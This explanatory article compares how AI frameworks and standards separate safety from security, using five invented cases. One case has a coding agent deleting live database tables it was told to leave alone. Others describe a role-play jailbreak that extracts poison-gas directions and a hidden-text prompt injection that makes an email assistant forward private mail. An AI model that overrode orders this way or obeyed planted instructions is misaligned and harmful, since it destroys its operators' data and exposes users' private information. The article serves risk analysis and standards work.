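# Where AI security frameworks draw the line between security and safety

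## Safety, security and five disputed cases

In the narrow sense, AI security protects an AI system and its data from attackers, while AI safety prevents harm that an AI system causes without an attack. Companies, standards bodies and governments publish frameworks that name and order AI risks so that organizations can assign, test and report them. Some cases are easy to classify. A thief who copies a company's model has breached its security, and a self-driving car that misreads a road sign in heavy rain has a safety problem. Frameworks differ on how to classify many failures of chatbots and coding assistants, such as when a user talks a model out of its rules, a model presents an invention as fact, or a program destroys records during ordinary work.

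### Accidents and attacks

The contrast between safety and security is much older than AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff illustrate it in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which is a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it from the message he receives. If his number differs from hers, something changed on the way.

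A checksum can detect changes caused by noise, but it fails against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum that passes Bob's comparison. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but Eve, unlike noise, can work around a defense, so the two problems need different tools. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a building, where sound structure is the safety side and locks are the security side, and good locks do nothing about faulty wiring.

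Safety and security engineering developed as separate disciplines, which Zhao (2026) compares in *此安全非彼安全* (in English, *Not All anquan Is the Same*). Safety engineers start from hazards. They ask how a component failure, a performance limit or an operator's mistake could lead to injury or damage, and they collect evidence such as failure rates. Security engineers start from assets and the people who might want them. They list possible routes of attack and hire testers to try them. Zhao includes "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "misuse" among the sources of security risk, and much of the argument over chatbots concerns this overlap.

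Safety and security also overlap in practice. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes and cause a crash that harms passengers just as an accidental brake failure would. Safety measures can also weaken security. For example, a maintenance password kept for emergencies gives an intruder one more thing to steal.

Writers on AI have broadened the meaning of both words. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines the safety of an AI system as its being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This wide sense of safety covers many attacks. The same glossary defines security narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Lin and colleagues trace the wide sense of safety to the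 field's early years. From the mid-2000s, its members worried mainly about hypothetical machines of superhuman ability. They used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from such machines, and paid little attention to the human attackers that security departments deal with. Lin and colleagues propose returning to the narrow senses and sorting problems by whether somebody intended the harm, but many people in the field do not follow this usage.

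### Languages with one word

English has separate words for safety and security, but the information-systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann observes that most languages do not separate the two. She lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. A contributor to *Security Culture*, a collection that grew out of a German security-policy blog, wondered as an outsider to the language whether Germans understand *Sicherheitskultur* as a culture of keeping people from danger or of stopping transgressions against some system of protections. The contributor felt that "security risk" in English always implies some kind of transgression.

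Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security. Engineers distinguish them with qualifiers, as in *gongneng anquan* for functional safety (the safety of electronic control systems) and *xinxi anquan* for information security, but "AI safety" and "AI security" are translated by the same phrase. Zhao's example is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the center of its work, but the usual Chinese translation of its name would be the same before and after the change.

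Zhao thinks this does real damage, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard on their list. An attacker could bypass the signature check on the car's software updates and install a version that changes how the car perceives the road. The makers' safety argument would then fail because of a security flaw. Reviewers who read only of an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the list of hazards was complete and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. The example is hypothetical, and Zhao counts no real reviews that went wrong in this way. Zhao proposes using *anbao*, a word from diplomacy and public protection, for security and keeping *anquan* for safety.

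### The security vocabulary

Information security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, part of the law on federal agencies' computer systems, defines information security as protection from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" in order to provide these three properties. Confidentiality means that information stays within authorized limits, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that people can get and use it when they need to. A leaked customer list is a loss of confidentiality, a forged bank balance a loss of integrity, and a website that will not load a loss of availability. The definition does not mention malice, and a clerk who deletes the wrong file also acts without authority.

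The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has applied this definition to AI. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* repeats the same list of nouns and adds that modification includes manipulating a model's behavior in unwanted ways. Someone who manipulates a chatbot just by typing a prompt may therefore count as having modified it.

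A vulnerability is, roughly, a weakness that lets something bad happen, but definitions differ on whether that has to be an attack. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathers more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability* from the agency's publications. Several cover a weakness that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". Others mention only exploitation, and one is as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term strictly, as a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit. Under the looser definitions, a system can have a vulnerability even if no attacker is ever involved.

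The adversary is the attacker. NIST's entry for *adversary* first defines the term as a person, group, organization or government that conducts detrimental activities or intends to. Another definition on the same page refers to an "entity" that is not authorized to access or modify information, but doesn't specify whether software could be such an entity.

### Models, applications and agents

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most people use a model through an application, which combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window, a filter or a connection to a company's files. Many frameworks call the application a "system" when they distinguish it from the model. The OWASP overview warns security reviewers against treating "the AI" as a single component, because a finding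 about the model may not hold for the application around it. A company that rents a model from a supplier still has to secure its own prompts and data and the permissions it grants.

Those permissions matter most for an agent, a model that can use tools to send mail, run code or change records, for example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) singles out this ability to act directly on connected systems as what separates agents from earlier generative AI. A mistake about a database that would lead a chatbot to write a false sentence may lead an agent to delete the database.

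The terms for what goes wrong are newer, and people use them loosely. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Users often disguise the request by wrapping it in a story or a role, or by spreading it over many innocent-looking messages. The result is usually a harmful output, which means text, images or code that can hurt someone or that breaks the developer's content rules, whatever caused it. In their table for chatbots, Lin and colleagues list defending against jailbreaks under security and keeping the model from generating harmful instructions under safety.

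Prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any document the model has to consult into one long text, so an instruction in the wrong place can take effect. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a customer might tell a shoe shop's chatbot to ignore its orders to discuss only shoes and get it to write a school essay, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Most jailbreaks are also direct prompt injections. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the user is typically the victim. Some writers use "prompt injection" for only one kind. The Singapore Consensus describes it as the manipulation of agents through hidden instructions,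 which fits the indirect kind, whereas Lin and colleagues' main example is an attacker who forces a model past its safety filters.

The remaining two terms, hallucination and misaligned behavior, don't involve an attacker. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. OWASP's list of risks for language models puts it under "misinformation". Misaligned behavior is conduct by a model that departs from what its developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity, or standing tendency, to act against human intentions, values or norms. A single bad act is weak evidence of such a tendency, because it may come from a factual mistake instead.

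### Five invented cases

The five cases below are inventions. Their details stay fixed, so that the same facts can go through each framework's rules.

1. The jailbreak case. A user asks a public chatbot how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the chatbot refuses. The user then presents the request as a scene in a novel and asks for a little more detail in each message. After a dozen messages the chatbot has given working directions. The user has an ordinary account, has seen nobody else's data and has changed nothing on the company's computers.

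2. The forwarded-mail case. A woman uses an AI assistant that can read and send her email. She asks it to summarize a web page about hotels. The page's owner has hidden a line of white text on the white background, with an order to forward the ten latest messages in the reader's mailbox to a certain address. The assistant writes the summary and also forwards the messages. She sees only the summary.

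3. The invented-refund case. A customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot whether he can return a sofa after using it. The chatbot replies that he has ninety days and will get all his money back. The shop has never had such a policy. He buys the sofa because of the answer, and the shop later refuses the refund. His question was an honest one, and no outsider had tampered with the chatbot.

4. The invented-package case. Programmers seldom write everything themselves; they download packages, ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries. A coding assistant recommends a package that does not exist. The first programmer to follow the advice gets an error message and loses a few minutes. The assistant, however, gives the same false name to many people. A criminal notices, registers the name and uploads a package that steals passwords, and the next programmer who takes the advice installs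 it. The criminal has never had any contact with the assistant or its developer.

5. The deleted-database case. An engineer asks a coding agent to repair a fault in a company's ordering software and tells it to leave the production database, the live one with real customers' orders, alone. The password that the company has given the agent nevertheless allows changes there. Partway through the job the agent treats several live tables as leftovers from a test and deletes them. The company loses two days of orders. Nobody attacked the agent, and nobody had planted anything in the material that it read.

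The label on a case like these affects who fixes the fault, because a company's security staff and the people who train its models are usually different teams with different tools. Zhao warns that a wrong term can lead to a wrong entry in a risk register and a wrong assignment of responsibility. The label also affects whether the finder is paid, since many companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws but exclude other kinds of fault. It can also determine which authority the company must tell. For US federal agencies, for instance, one branch of the U.S. Code's definition of an "incident" requires a threat to the three properties "without lawful authority", and another requires an actual or imminent breach of law or of security or acceptable-use policies. The agent in the deleted-database case held a valid password but had been ordered not to use it in that way. If a company has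 separate insurance policies for cyberattacks and for its own professional mistakes, the label also affects which insurer pays.

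## Three tests for telling a security problem from a safety problem

People who sort AI failures into security and safety mostly use one of three tests, often without saying which. Under the adversary test, a failure is a security problem if somebody attacked the system and a safety problem otherwise. The violation test counts a failure as a security problem, whatever its cause, if it compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or if someone exceeded their authority. The direction test assigns protecting the system from people to security and protecting people from the system to safety. Engineers applied all three tests to power plants and other industrial systems before anyone applied them to chatbots.

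### The adversary test

Lin and colleagues base their definitions on the adversary test, partly in response to a 2024 complaint by Qi and colleagues that researchers use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. They define a safe AI system as one that does not cause unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. A secure system withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. These definitions separate safety from security by intent, but the definition of security also includes the violation test, which causes problems with jailbreaks.

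On their account, a security problem needs an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset can be the model itself, its training data, the computers it runs on or the functions it performs. The adversary might be a criminal group, a hostile state or a malicious insider, and the vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can use. In the forwarded-mail case, the asset is the woman's messages, the adversary is the owner of the web page, and the vulnerability is the model's inability to tell an order from the text it is reading. The invented-refund case has no adversary, so it is not a security problem. In slides from October 2025, Lin arranges failures along a line from pure accident to pure attack. Hardware failure is at the accidental end, followed by biased training data and poor maintenance, then the exploitation of known bugs, and finally inputs that an attacker has crafted to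 fool a model.

The same division appears in older work on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and pipelines. Kriaa's (2016) doctoral thesis on these systems ties safety to accidental risks and security to malicious ones, but offers these only as working definitions for the thesis. *Intentional* may be the wrong word for what separates security from safety, however. *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* (2019) points out that safety researchers also study intentional acts, and proposes dividing malicious from non-malicious causes instead. For example, a worker who props open a fire door to save himself a walk acts intentionally but not maliciously.

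A test can also leave out motive. *Definitions*, a set of course slides by Sans, describes safety as getting reasonable outputs for reasonable inputs, and security as getting reasonable outputs even for unreasonable ones. A tester could apply that distinction without knowing anything about the user.

### The violation test

The U.S. Code's definition of information security, which lists unauthorized acts and three properties (confidentiality, integrity and availability), is a version of the violation test. Kriaa's account of dependability shows that the three properties alone do little to set security apart. Dependability is the older engineering term for a system's ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. It already includes integrity and availability, so security adds only confidentiality. A failed disk can make records unavailable just as a burglar can. Kriaa therefore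 separates the fields by the kind of act behind the loss. Dependability engineers traditionally dealt with accidental loss or alteration of data, while security deals with unauthorized acts. The distinction thus depends mostly on whether the act was authorized, which is the hardest part of the test to answer for an AI agent.

The priority order of the properties also varies. Office systems conventionally put confidentiality first and availability last, while control systems reverse this order because a plant has to keep running. A company that lets an agent alter live records is in a position somewhat closer to a plant's.

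### The direction test

Hankin, a computing professor at Imperial College London, argues in *The interaction between safety and security* that contrasting accidents with malicious actors misses something essential about both concepts. Hankin proposes instead that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment. "Environment" means whatever lies outside the system, including people. Bloomfield and Netkachova define safety the same way, and they give a definition because the two professions use the same terms for different concepts. *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats* also associates security with the computer system and safety with its environment. *Safety Versus Security*, a paper on nuclear plants by Clements, StJohn-Green and mitcdh, credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with a shorter version: for safety the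 system must not harm the world, and for security "the world must not harm the system".

*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) uses the adversary and direction tests together. It compares existing definitions by whether the risk is malicious or accidental and by whether the harm falls on the system or on its environment. Applying this scheme to the definitions then current in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications revealed inconsistencies and overlaps. Combining the tests can also leave gaps. If safety means accidents that harm the surroundings and security means attacks, then an accident that damages only the system itself, as may have happened in the deleted-database case, fits neither definition.

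### The five cases under each test

In the table, "safety" under the violation test means only that the failure is not a security problem.

| Case | Adversary test | Violation test | Direction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Security: the user works around a refusal | Safety, unless a change in the model's behavior counts as a loss of integrity | Safety: the gas endangers people |
| Forwarded mail | Security: the page's owner planted the order | Security: private mail got out | Security if the mailbox is part of the system; safety if the system is the assistant alone |
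| Invented refund | Safety: nobody attacked | Safety: no secret leaked and no record changed | Safety: the customer loses money |
| Invented package | Safety for the first programmer; security once the criminal registers the name | Safety for the first programmer; security once passwords leak | Safety if the system is the assistant; security if it includes the victim's computer |
| Deleted database | Safety: nobody attacked | Security: live records vanished against orders | Safety if the system is the agent; neither if it is all the company's software |

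The tests agree on the invented refund however they are read, but "safety" may still be the wrong name for the problem. Hankin associates safety with risk to life and limb, and thinks it only really arises for systems that control physical devices, so a customer with an unwanted sofa would have neither a safety problem nor a security problem. The definition from Lin and colleagues is broad enough to include this customer, because it covers harm to individuals without specifying the kind of harm.

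The tests disagree most about the jailbreak. It is a security problem under the adversary test because someone deliberately defeats a defense. But the user hasn't read anyone's data or altered anything, so on a traditional reading, confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact. Under the direction test it is a safety problem, because the people the gas might kill are outside the system.

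The adversary and violation tests swap results for the deleted database. It is a security problem under the violation test because integrity and availability were lost, but a safety problem under the adversary test because the deletion was an accident.

The invented package is also awkward because the results of the adversary and violation tests both change partway through the story, although the assistant does the same thing throughout. It gave the first programmer and the next the same false package name. The change was in a public registry that the assistant's developer doesn't control.

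The disagreement over the forwarded mail depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the mailbox, an outsider got in and took something. If the system is only the assistant, it was undamaged but harmed the woman using it.

### Classifying a fault before anyone knows the cause

An engineer who finds the order tables missing on Monday can't yet tell whether an intruder, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake removed them. The company can't apply the adversary test until someone has gone through the logs, but it has to decide whom to call before then. In the jailbreak case, even complete logs may not show the user's motive, since a novelist and a poisoner could type the same dozen messages.

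Defenders of the test can reply that what matters is whether an adversary could use the weakness, not whether one has. Lin and colleagues already allow this, since they require only that a vulnerability be a weakness an adversary can exploit. An engineer could then classify a fault before anyone has exploited it. But nearly every predictable fault would become a security problem. Lin and colleagues observe that an adversary can exploit a predictable bias, which they call a safety flaw, to spread targeted disinformation.

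Under this version, the invented package is a security problem from the first bad recommendation, before any criminal has noticed it. This seems right for the team that has to repair the assistant, because they gain nothing by waiting for the criminal. But this version classifies weaknesses, while the test in the table classifies incidents. If a framework doesn't specify which it means, its readers will give different answers about the same case.

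Sans's version judges the input, so it doesn't need to establish motive. It handles clear cases well, such as a reasonable question about returning a sofa or an unreasonable order written in white text on a white page. The jailbreak is harder to classify because the user asks for only a little more detail each time, and any one of the messages might seem reasonable on its own.

### Faults open to both accident and attack

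Kriaa retells a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock when a sensor detected weight on the roof, so that passengers could get out if the car rolled over. A thief whom the police had caught explained that jumping on the roof also unlocked the doors.

Lin's slides give an AI example of this kind of fault: a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. If the cause is biased training data or a hallucination, Lin recommends better training; if it is a jailbreak, the remedy is to check and filter the input. Some repairs address both kinds of problem. In the deleted-database case, a password with fewer permissions would have stopped the agent's mistake, and it would also stop an attacker who had planted an order to delete the tables. Similarly, a keyed authentication code on Alice's message to Bob exposes Eve's forgery but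 also detects ordinary noise, and Kriaa cites a proposal by the engineer Novak to use such codes in place of checksums.

The best reply to this is that attacks are harder to estimate than accidents. Safety engineers can learn from past accidents because hazards stay fairly stable over time. Attacks depend on who the attacker is, what he knows and how badly he wants to succeed, and Kriaa reports that security specialists don't always accept probabilities for this reason. *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and argues that probability has no proper place in security, so it rejects the usual safety definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Clements and colleagues note that safety analysts at a nuclear plant may treat the simultaneous failure of every backup pump as improbable, but an intelligent adversary can arrange it.

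The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A company might accept a wrong dosage that appears once in a million ordinary conversations. If somebody finds a wording that produces it every time, the company can no longer use that rate to predict how often people will see it.

So the cause matters when someone assesses a fault. That is a reason to analyze the medical chatbot twice, once for ordinary users and once for hostile ones, but it doesn't show that the fault belongs under only one heading.

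### The customer as the adversary

In a jailbreak, the adversary is a customer typing text into an interface built for that purpose. This customer is an odd addition to the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list, who are hackers, criminal organizations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

The asset is also hard to identify, because nobody has stolen the model or its data. Lin and colleagues count the model's behavior as an asset too, so for them the attack is on the model's refusal. But by that definition, the shoe-shop customer who gets the chatbot to write a school essay has also attacked an asset. And the people endangered by the gas own none of these assets, whereas a thief who copies a company's model harms the company that owns it.

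Replacing "intentional" with "malicious" makes this worse. The poisoner's conversation would be a security problem and the novelist's would not, although the chatbot gave both the same directions and the developer has to fix the same flaw.

Defenders do better to test whether the source of a problem adapts to their defenses. If a developer blocks requests that take the form of a novel, the user can try a play or another language. Eve adapts in the same way when she computes a new checksum, but noise and hallucinations don't change in response to a filter. A developer who only fixes jailbreaks one by one will therefore keep finding new ones, whatever the users' motives are. This test helps developers choose tools without having to know what the user wanted. But it also covers the customer with the school essay, who can adapt just as well, so a company that uses the test needs a separate scale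 for how much each case matters.

### Uncertain authority and uncertain boundaries

The violation test has a practical advantage over the adversary test because investigators can often apply it at once. They can see that the mail left the mailbox or the tables are gone without knowing what anyone intended. But they must also decide what the agent had authority to do, which can be difficult. The agent that deleted the database had a valid password and an order not to touch the tables. If the engineer's order defined its authority, the agent exceeded it. If the password did, the agent stayed within its authority, and the loss looks like an accident of the kind dependability engineers have always handled.

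The agent mistook live tables for leftovers from a test. An employee who has a key to the archive and enters against orders is different, because he knows which room he is entering, and a security department could reasonably treat him as an intruder. If a misreading like the agent's also counts as exceeding one's authority, then a large share of agents' mistakes with data become security problems. Defenders of the violation test can consistently accept that result, since the U.S. Code's definition already covers a clerk's honest mistake, but they would be accepting that security involves much more than keeping attackers out.

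The test's other weakness is that, on the traditional reading, it leaves out the jailbreak, the case that could kill people. The usual remedy is to say that a model's behavior has integrity, as OWASP does when it counts manipulating that behavior as modification. Lin and colleagues seem to need the same remedy, because their definition of security requires preserving the three properties and they classify jailbreaking as a security problem. But the remedy works only by bringing back the requirement of an adversary. The furniture shop's chatbot also departed from the behavior its owner wanted when it made up a refund policy, and that case stays out of security because nobody manipulated the chatbot.

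Clements and colleagues object that the two halves of the direction test are not symmetrical, because an attacker commonly changes the system first, and the changed system then harms people. The Trisis malware, for example, attacked safety equipment itself, the devices that return a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The jailbreak has the same two steps: the user acts on the chatbot, and the chatbot's instructions then endanger others. Someone who looks at the first step will call it a security problem, while someone who looks at the second will call it a safety problem. Bloomfield and Netkachova write in a heading, "If it is not secure it's not safe". Hankin reports that not everyone agrees, since an insecure component may do no harm if the rest of the system constrains it tightly enough.

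Supporters of the direction test could answer that the trouble over the mailbox and the database comes from a vague system boundary, and that a company can fix this by writing down where its system ends before it classifies anything. That works well inside one company but less well between two, because each may draw the boundary differently. The developer of the email assistant may draw it around the assistant and see a product that harmed its user, while whoever runs the woman's mail service may draw it around the mailbox and see a theft.

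## How trustworthiness standards define "safe" and "secure and resilient"

Standards for trustworthy AI list the properties a system should have, usually with safety and security as separate properties. The best-known list is in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Three of its seven entries are "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient". The other four concern accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

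### Borrowed definitions in the NIST framework

NIST took much of its wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2022. By the vocabulary's definition, which NIST quotes, a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". NIST also quotes the definitions of reliability (performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions), accuracy (closeness to the true value) and robustness (maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances). It groups the last three under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the base for every other characteristic.

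NIST adapted its definition of resilience from the same vocabulary. A resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events and unexpected changes in its environment or use, or at least maintains its functions through change and fails gracefully when necessary. NIST credits no outside source for its definition of security, which is a form of the violation test. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use.

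Suppose a parcel company uses a model to read addresses. The model is robust if it can still read smudged labels. It is resilient if it recovers quickly from a power cut or passes the parcels to staff until it does. It is secure if an intruder can't copy the address list or redirect the parcels.

NIST's explanations blur these differences. Security "includes resilience" but also covers avoiding, protecting against, responding to or recovering from attacks. Resilience "relates to robustness" but also covers adversarial use and misuse of a model. A robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings, which is hard to distinguish from safety.

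Some of the blurring between safety and security may come from the vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) takes its terms from existing ISO and IEC collections and keeps several definitions of some characteristics for different fields. According to ISO/IEC's summary, it lists resilience, robustness, safety and security separately but treats reliability from both a system and a cybersecurity perspective. This method does not guarantee that each failure fits under exactly one term. The 2022 edition is still current after a periodic review that ISO/IEC closed in December 2025.

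The definition of safety doesn't specify causes, so a system that endangers people because someone tampered with it is as unsafe as one with a fault of its own. Safety is judged under "defined conditions", but the definition doesn't specify who defines them. In the jailbreak case, a developer could limit the conditions to ordinary questions from honest users, and the chatbot would count as safe even though it gave out directions for making a poisonous gas. It would be unsafe if the developer included foreseeable trickery. The chatbot has a resilience problem either way, because NIST's account of resilience covers misuse.

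### The refund and the database under the NIST definitions

The chatbot's answer was far from the shop's real policy, so the invented refund is mainly a failure of accuracy and belongs under "valid and reliable". It isn't a security failure, because nobody gained access to anything. Whether it is also a safety failure depends on what "property" covers. A lawyer might count the customer's money, but NIST advises taking cues from safety work in transportation and healthcare and gives priority to risks of serious injury or death, which suggests it has physical damage in mind.

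The refund could still involve a second characteristic, transparency, because NIST's discussion of it includes how people learn that an AI system has caused a bad outcome. A shop that discovers the chatbot's error and doesn't tell the customer would do badly on transparency as well as accuracy. NIST also observes that developers and deployers may see a characteristic differently. The model's developer might accept one wrong answer in many thousands, while the shop has to deal with a customer who relied on that answer.

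The database deletion falls short on several characteristics at once. The agent was unreliable because it changed tables that the engineer had told it to leave alone. The deletion also looks like a security failure because integrity and availability were lost, although the company can object that a valid password made the access authorized. Resilience doesn't depend on whether access was authorized. NIST applies the term to the "ecosystems" around AI systems as well as to the systems themselves. A company with an up-to-date backup could have restored the tables, but this one lost two days of orders. Since security "includes resilience", the framework, read literally, counts this as a security failure even though nobody attacked.

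The possible fixes also fall under more than one part of the framework. NIST's advice on safety includes letting people intervene when a system deviates from what it should do, so the company could require an engineer to approve every deletion. It could also use a password with fewer permissions, which falls under security.

### Confabulation and information security

In 2024, NIST published AI 600-1, a supplement on generative AI. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and information security. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, identifies information security as the ninth.

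This list classifies the invented refund policy more precisely than the general framework does, as a confabulation. The invented package also starts as a confabulation, but becomes an information security problem when the criminal registers the false name. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, Autio, who worked on the supplement, explained that its writers carefully differentiated the risks to avoid overlap, but that many are interrelated.

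The deleted database fits less well. The agent mistook the tables for leftovers, which resembles a confabulation, but the company lost its orders because the agent deleted the tables, which didn't require anyone to believe a false statement.

NIST is revising its general framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to an update on the framework's web page, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction gives no reason to change the definitions of "safe" or "secure and resilient", which mention none of these topics.

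NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which adds priorities for AI to its separate Cybersecurity Framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the draft does not replace any existing framework. NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026.

### Article 15 and the European draft standard

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article's fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups as one way to make a system robust. The fifth covers attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Both paragraphs call for systems to be "resilient", so the Act treats resilience to accidents separately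 from resilience to attacks, whereas NIST puts both in one entry with security.

The furniture shop's chatbot and the coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the wording can still be applied to them. The invented refund would be a failure of accuracy. The deleted database and the missing backup would both be failures of robustness, although the missing backup counted toward security under NIST's definitions.

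The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support the fifth paragraph. They released a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), for comment in May 2026 and planned to publish the standard in January 2027. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The draft uses both the adversary test and the violation test. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems as making them resilient against "malicious third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. But it defines a cybersecurity *incident* as any event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system or its assets. If the order tables count as assets, the database deletion is a cybersecurity incident even though no malicious third party caused it.

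A note to the definition might remove this contradiction. Under the note, an event becomes an incident when it has, or could have, adverse "cybersecurity consequences". If "cybersecurity" keeps its defined meaning there, an incident requires a malicious third party. The definition would then be much narrower than it first appears, and a company that reads it without the note would record accidents that a company applying the note would leave out.

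CEN-CENELEC's draft also has an unusually broad definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness", while the U.S. Code's definition concerns improper changes and destruction. A false refund policy is not accurate, so someone could argue that the chatbot's answer was a loss of integrity and therefore a cybersecurity incident. The argument is weak if the asset is the shop's own record of its policy, which stayed accurate and complete, but stronger if the chatbot's answers are themselves assets.

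The invented package shows a similar problem with the term *model flaw*. The draft defines it as a weakness in a model "that is exploited" to compromise security, reliability or intended behavior, but a note adds that such flaws exist independently of external attacks. Under the definition alone, the assistant's tendency to invent the same package name would become a flaw only when the criminal exploited it. The note makes more sense, because the draft also has a section on preventing and detecting model flaws, and a developer can hardly prevent a flaw that doesn't exist until an attacker uses it.

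These inconsistencies probably come from combining vocabularies. The drafters took their definition of cybersecurity from the AI Act and the three properties from ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. They took basic terms such as "machine learning" and "inference" from ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary published as *Information technology* (2022).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which AI standards can skip the formal vote if the first round of comments ends in approval. The committee then deals with those comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this route, its definitions could come into use largely unchanged, and critics of the wording may have to wait for a later edition.

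### An international standard for attacks

The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 is more consistent because it covers less. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on October 14, 2026, to help organizations understand, detect and mitigate security threats specific to AI systems. It discusses at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, and gives about a page of advice on each, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide for security practitioners.

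The guide criticizes the standard for largely ignoring insider threats and accidental causes such as design flaws and bugs. By that account, the standard covers neither the invented refund nor the deleted database. The guide also says that the standard addresses threats to the owner of an AI system, not threats to users or third parties. A company could consult it about attacks on its chatbot, but would find little about the people a poisonous gas might kill.

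### Malicious use as a safety problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts from the harm instead. Its broad sense of safety covers malicious misuse, so the jailbreak is a safety problem. The glossary limits security to technical interference, which makes the jailbreak a security problem too only if typing a story into a chatbot counts as such interference. The entry on robustness suggests that the jailbreak belongs under safety. It defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, which includes withstanding malicious users who try to make a system act harmfully.

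NIST treats robustness mainly as a matter of performance and places it under "valid and reliable". Its use of *resilience* differs even more from that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which applies the term to the ability of societies to absorb and recover from shocks. That definition would hardly cover a company's lack of a backup.

This glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which can cause incorrect outputs or disruption. The invented refund and the deleted database are both malfunctions under this definition. Malfunctions that cause harm come under safety. The glossary treats security partly as a means to safety, giving poor cybersecurity as an example of a risk factor because it could help malicious actors obtain and misuse an AI system.

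*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as the broader category, covering unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as the protection of an agent and its assets from adversaries. In the forwarded-mail case, the hidden instruction is a security failure, and the woman's loss of privacy is the resulting safety harm. A company using this framework would record both and link them.

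### Separate properties and shared incidents

The table shows how the wording of each document places the two cases without an attacker.

| Document | Invented refund | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Valid and reliable | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient; safe too if records count as property |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy | Robustness |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft | Incident only if the chatbot's answer is an asset | Incident if the tables are assets, unless an incident requires an attacker |
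| ISO/IEC 27090 | Not covered | Not covered |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Safety, as a malfunction | Safety, as a malfunction |

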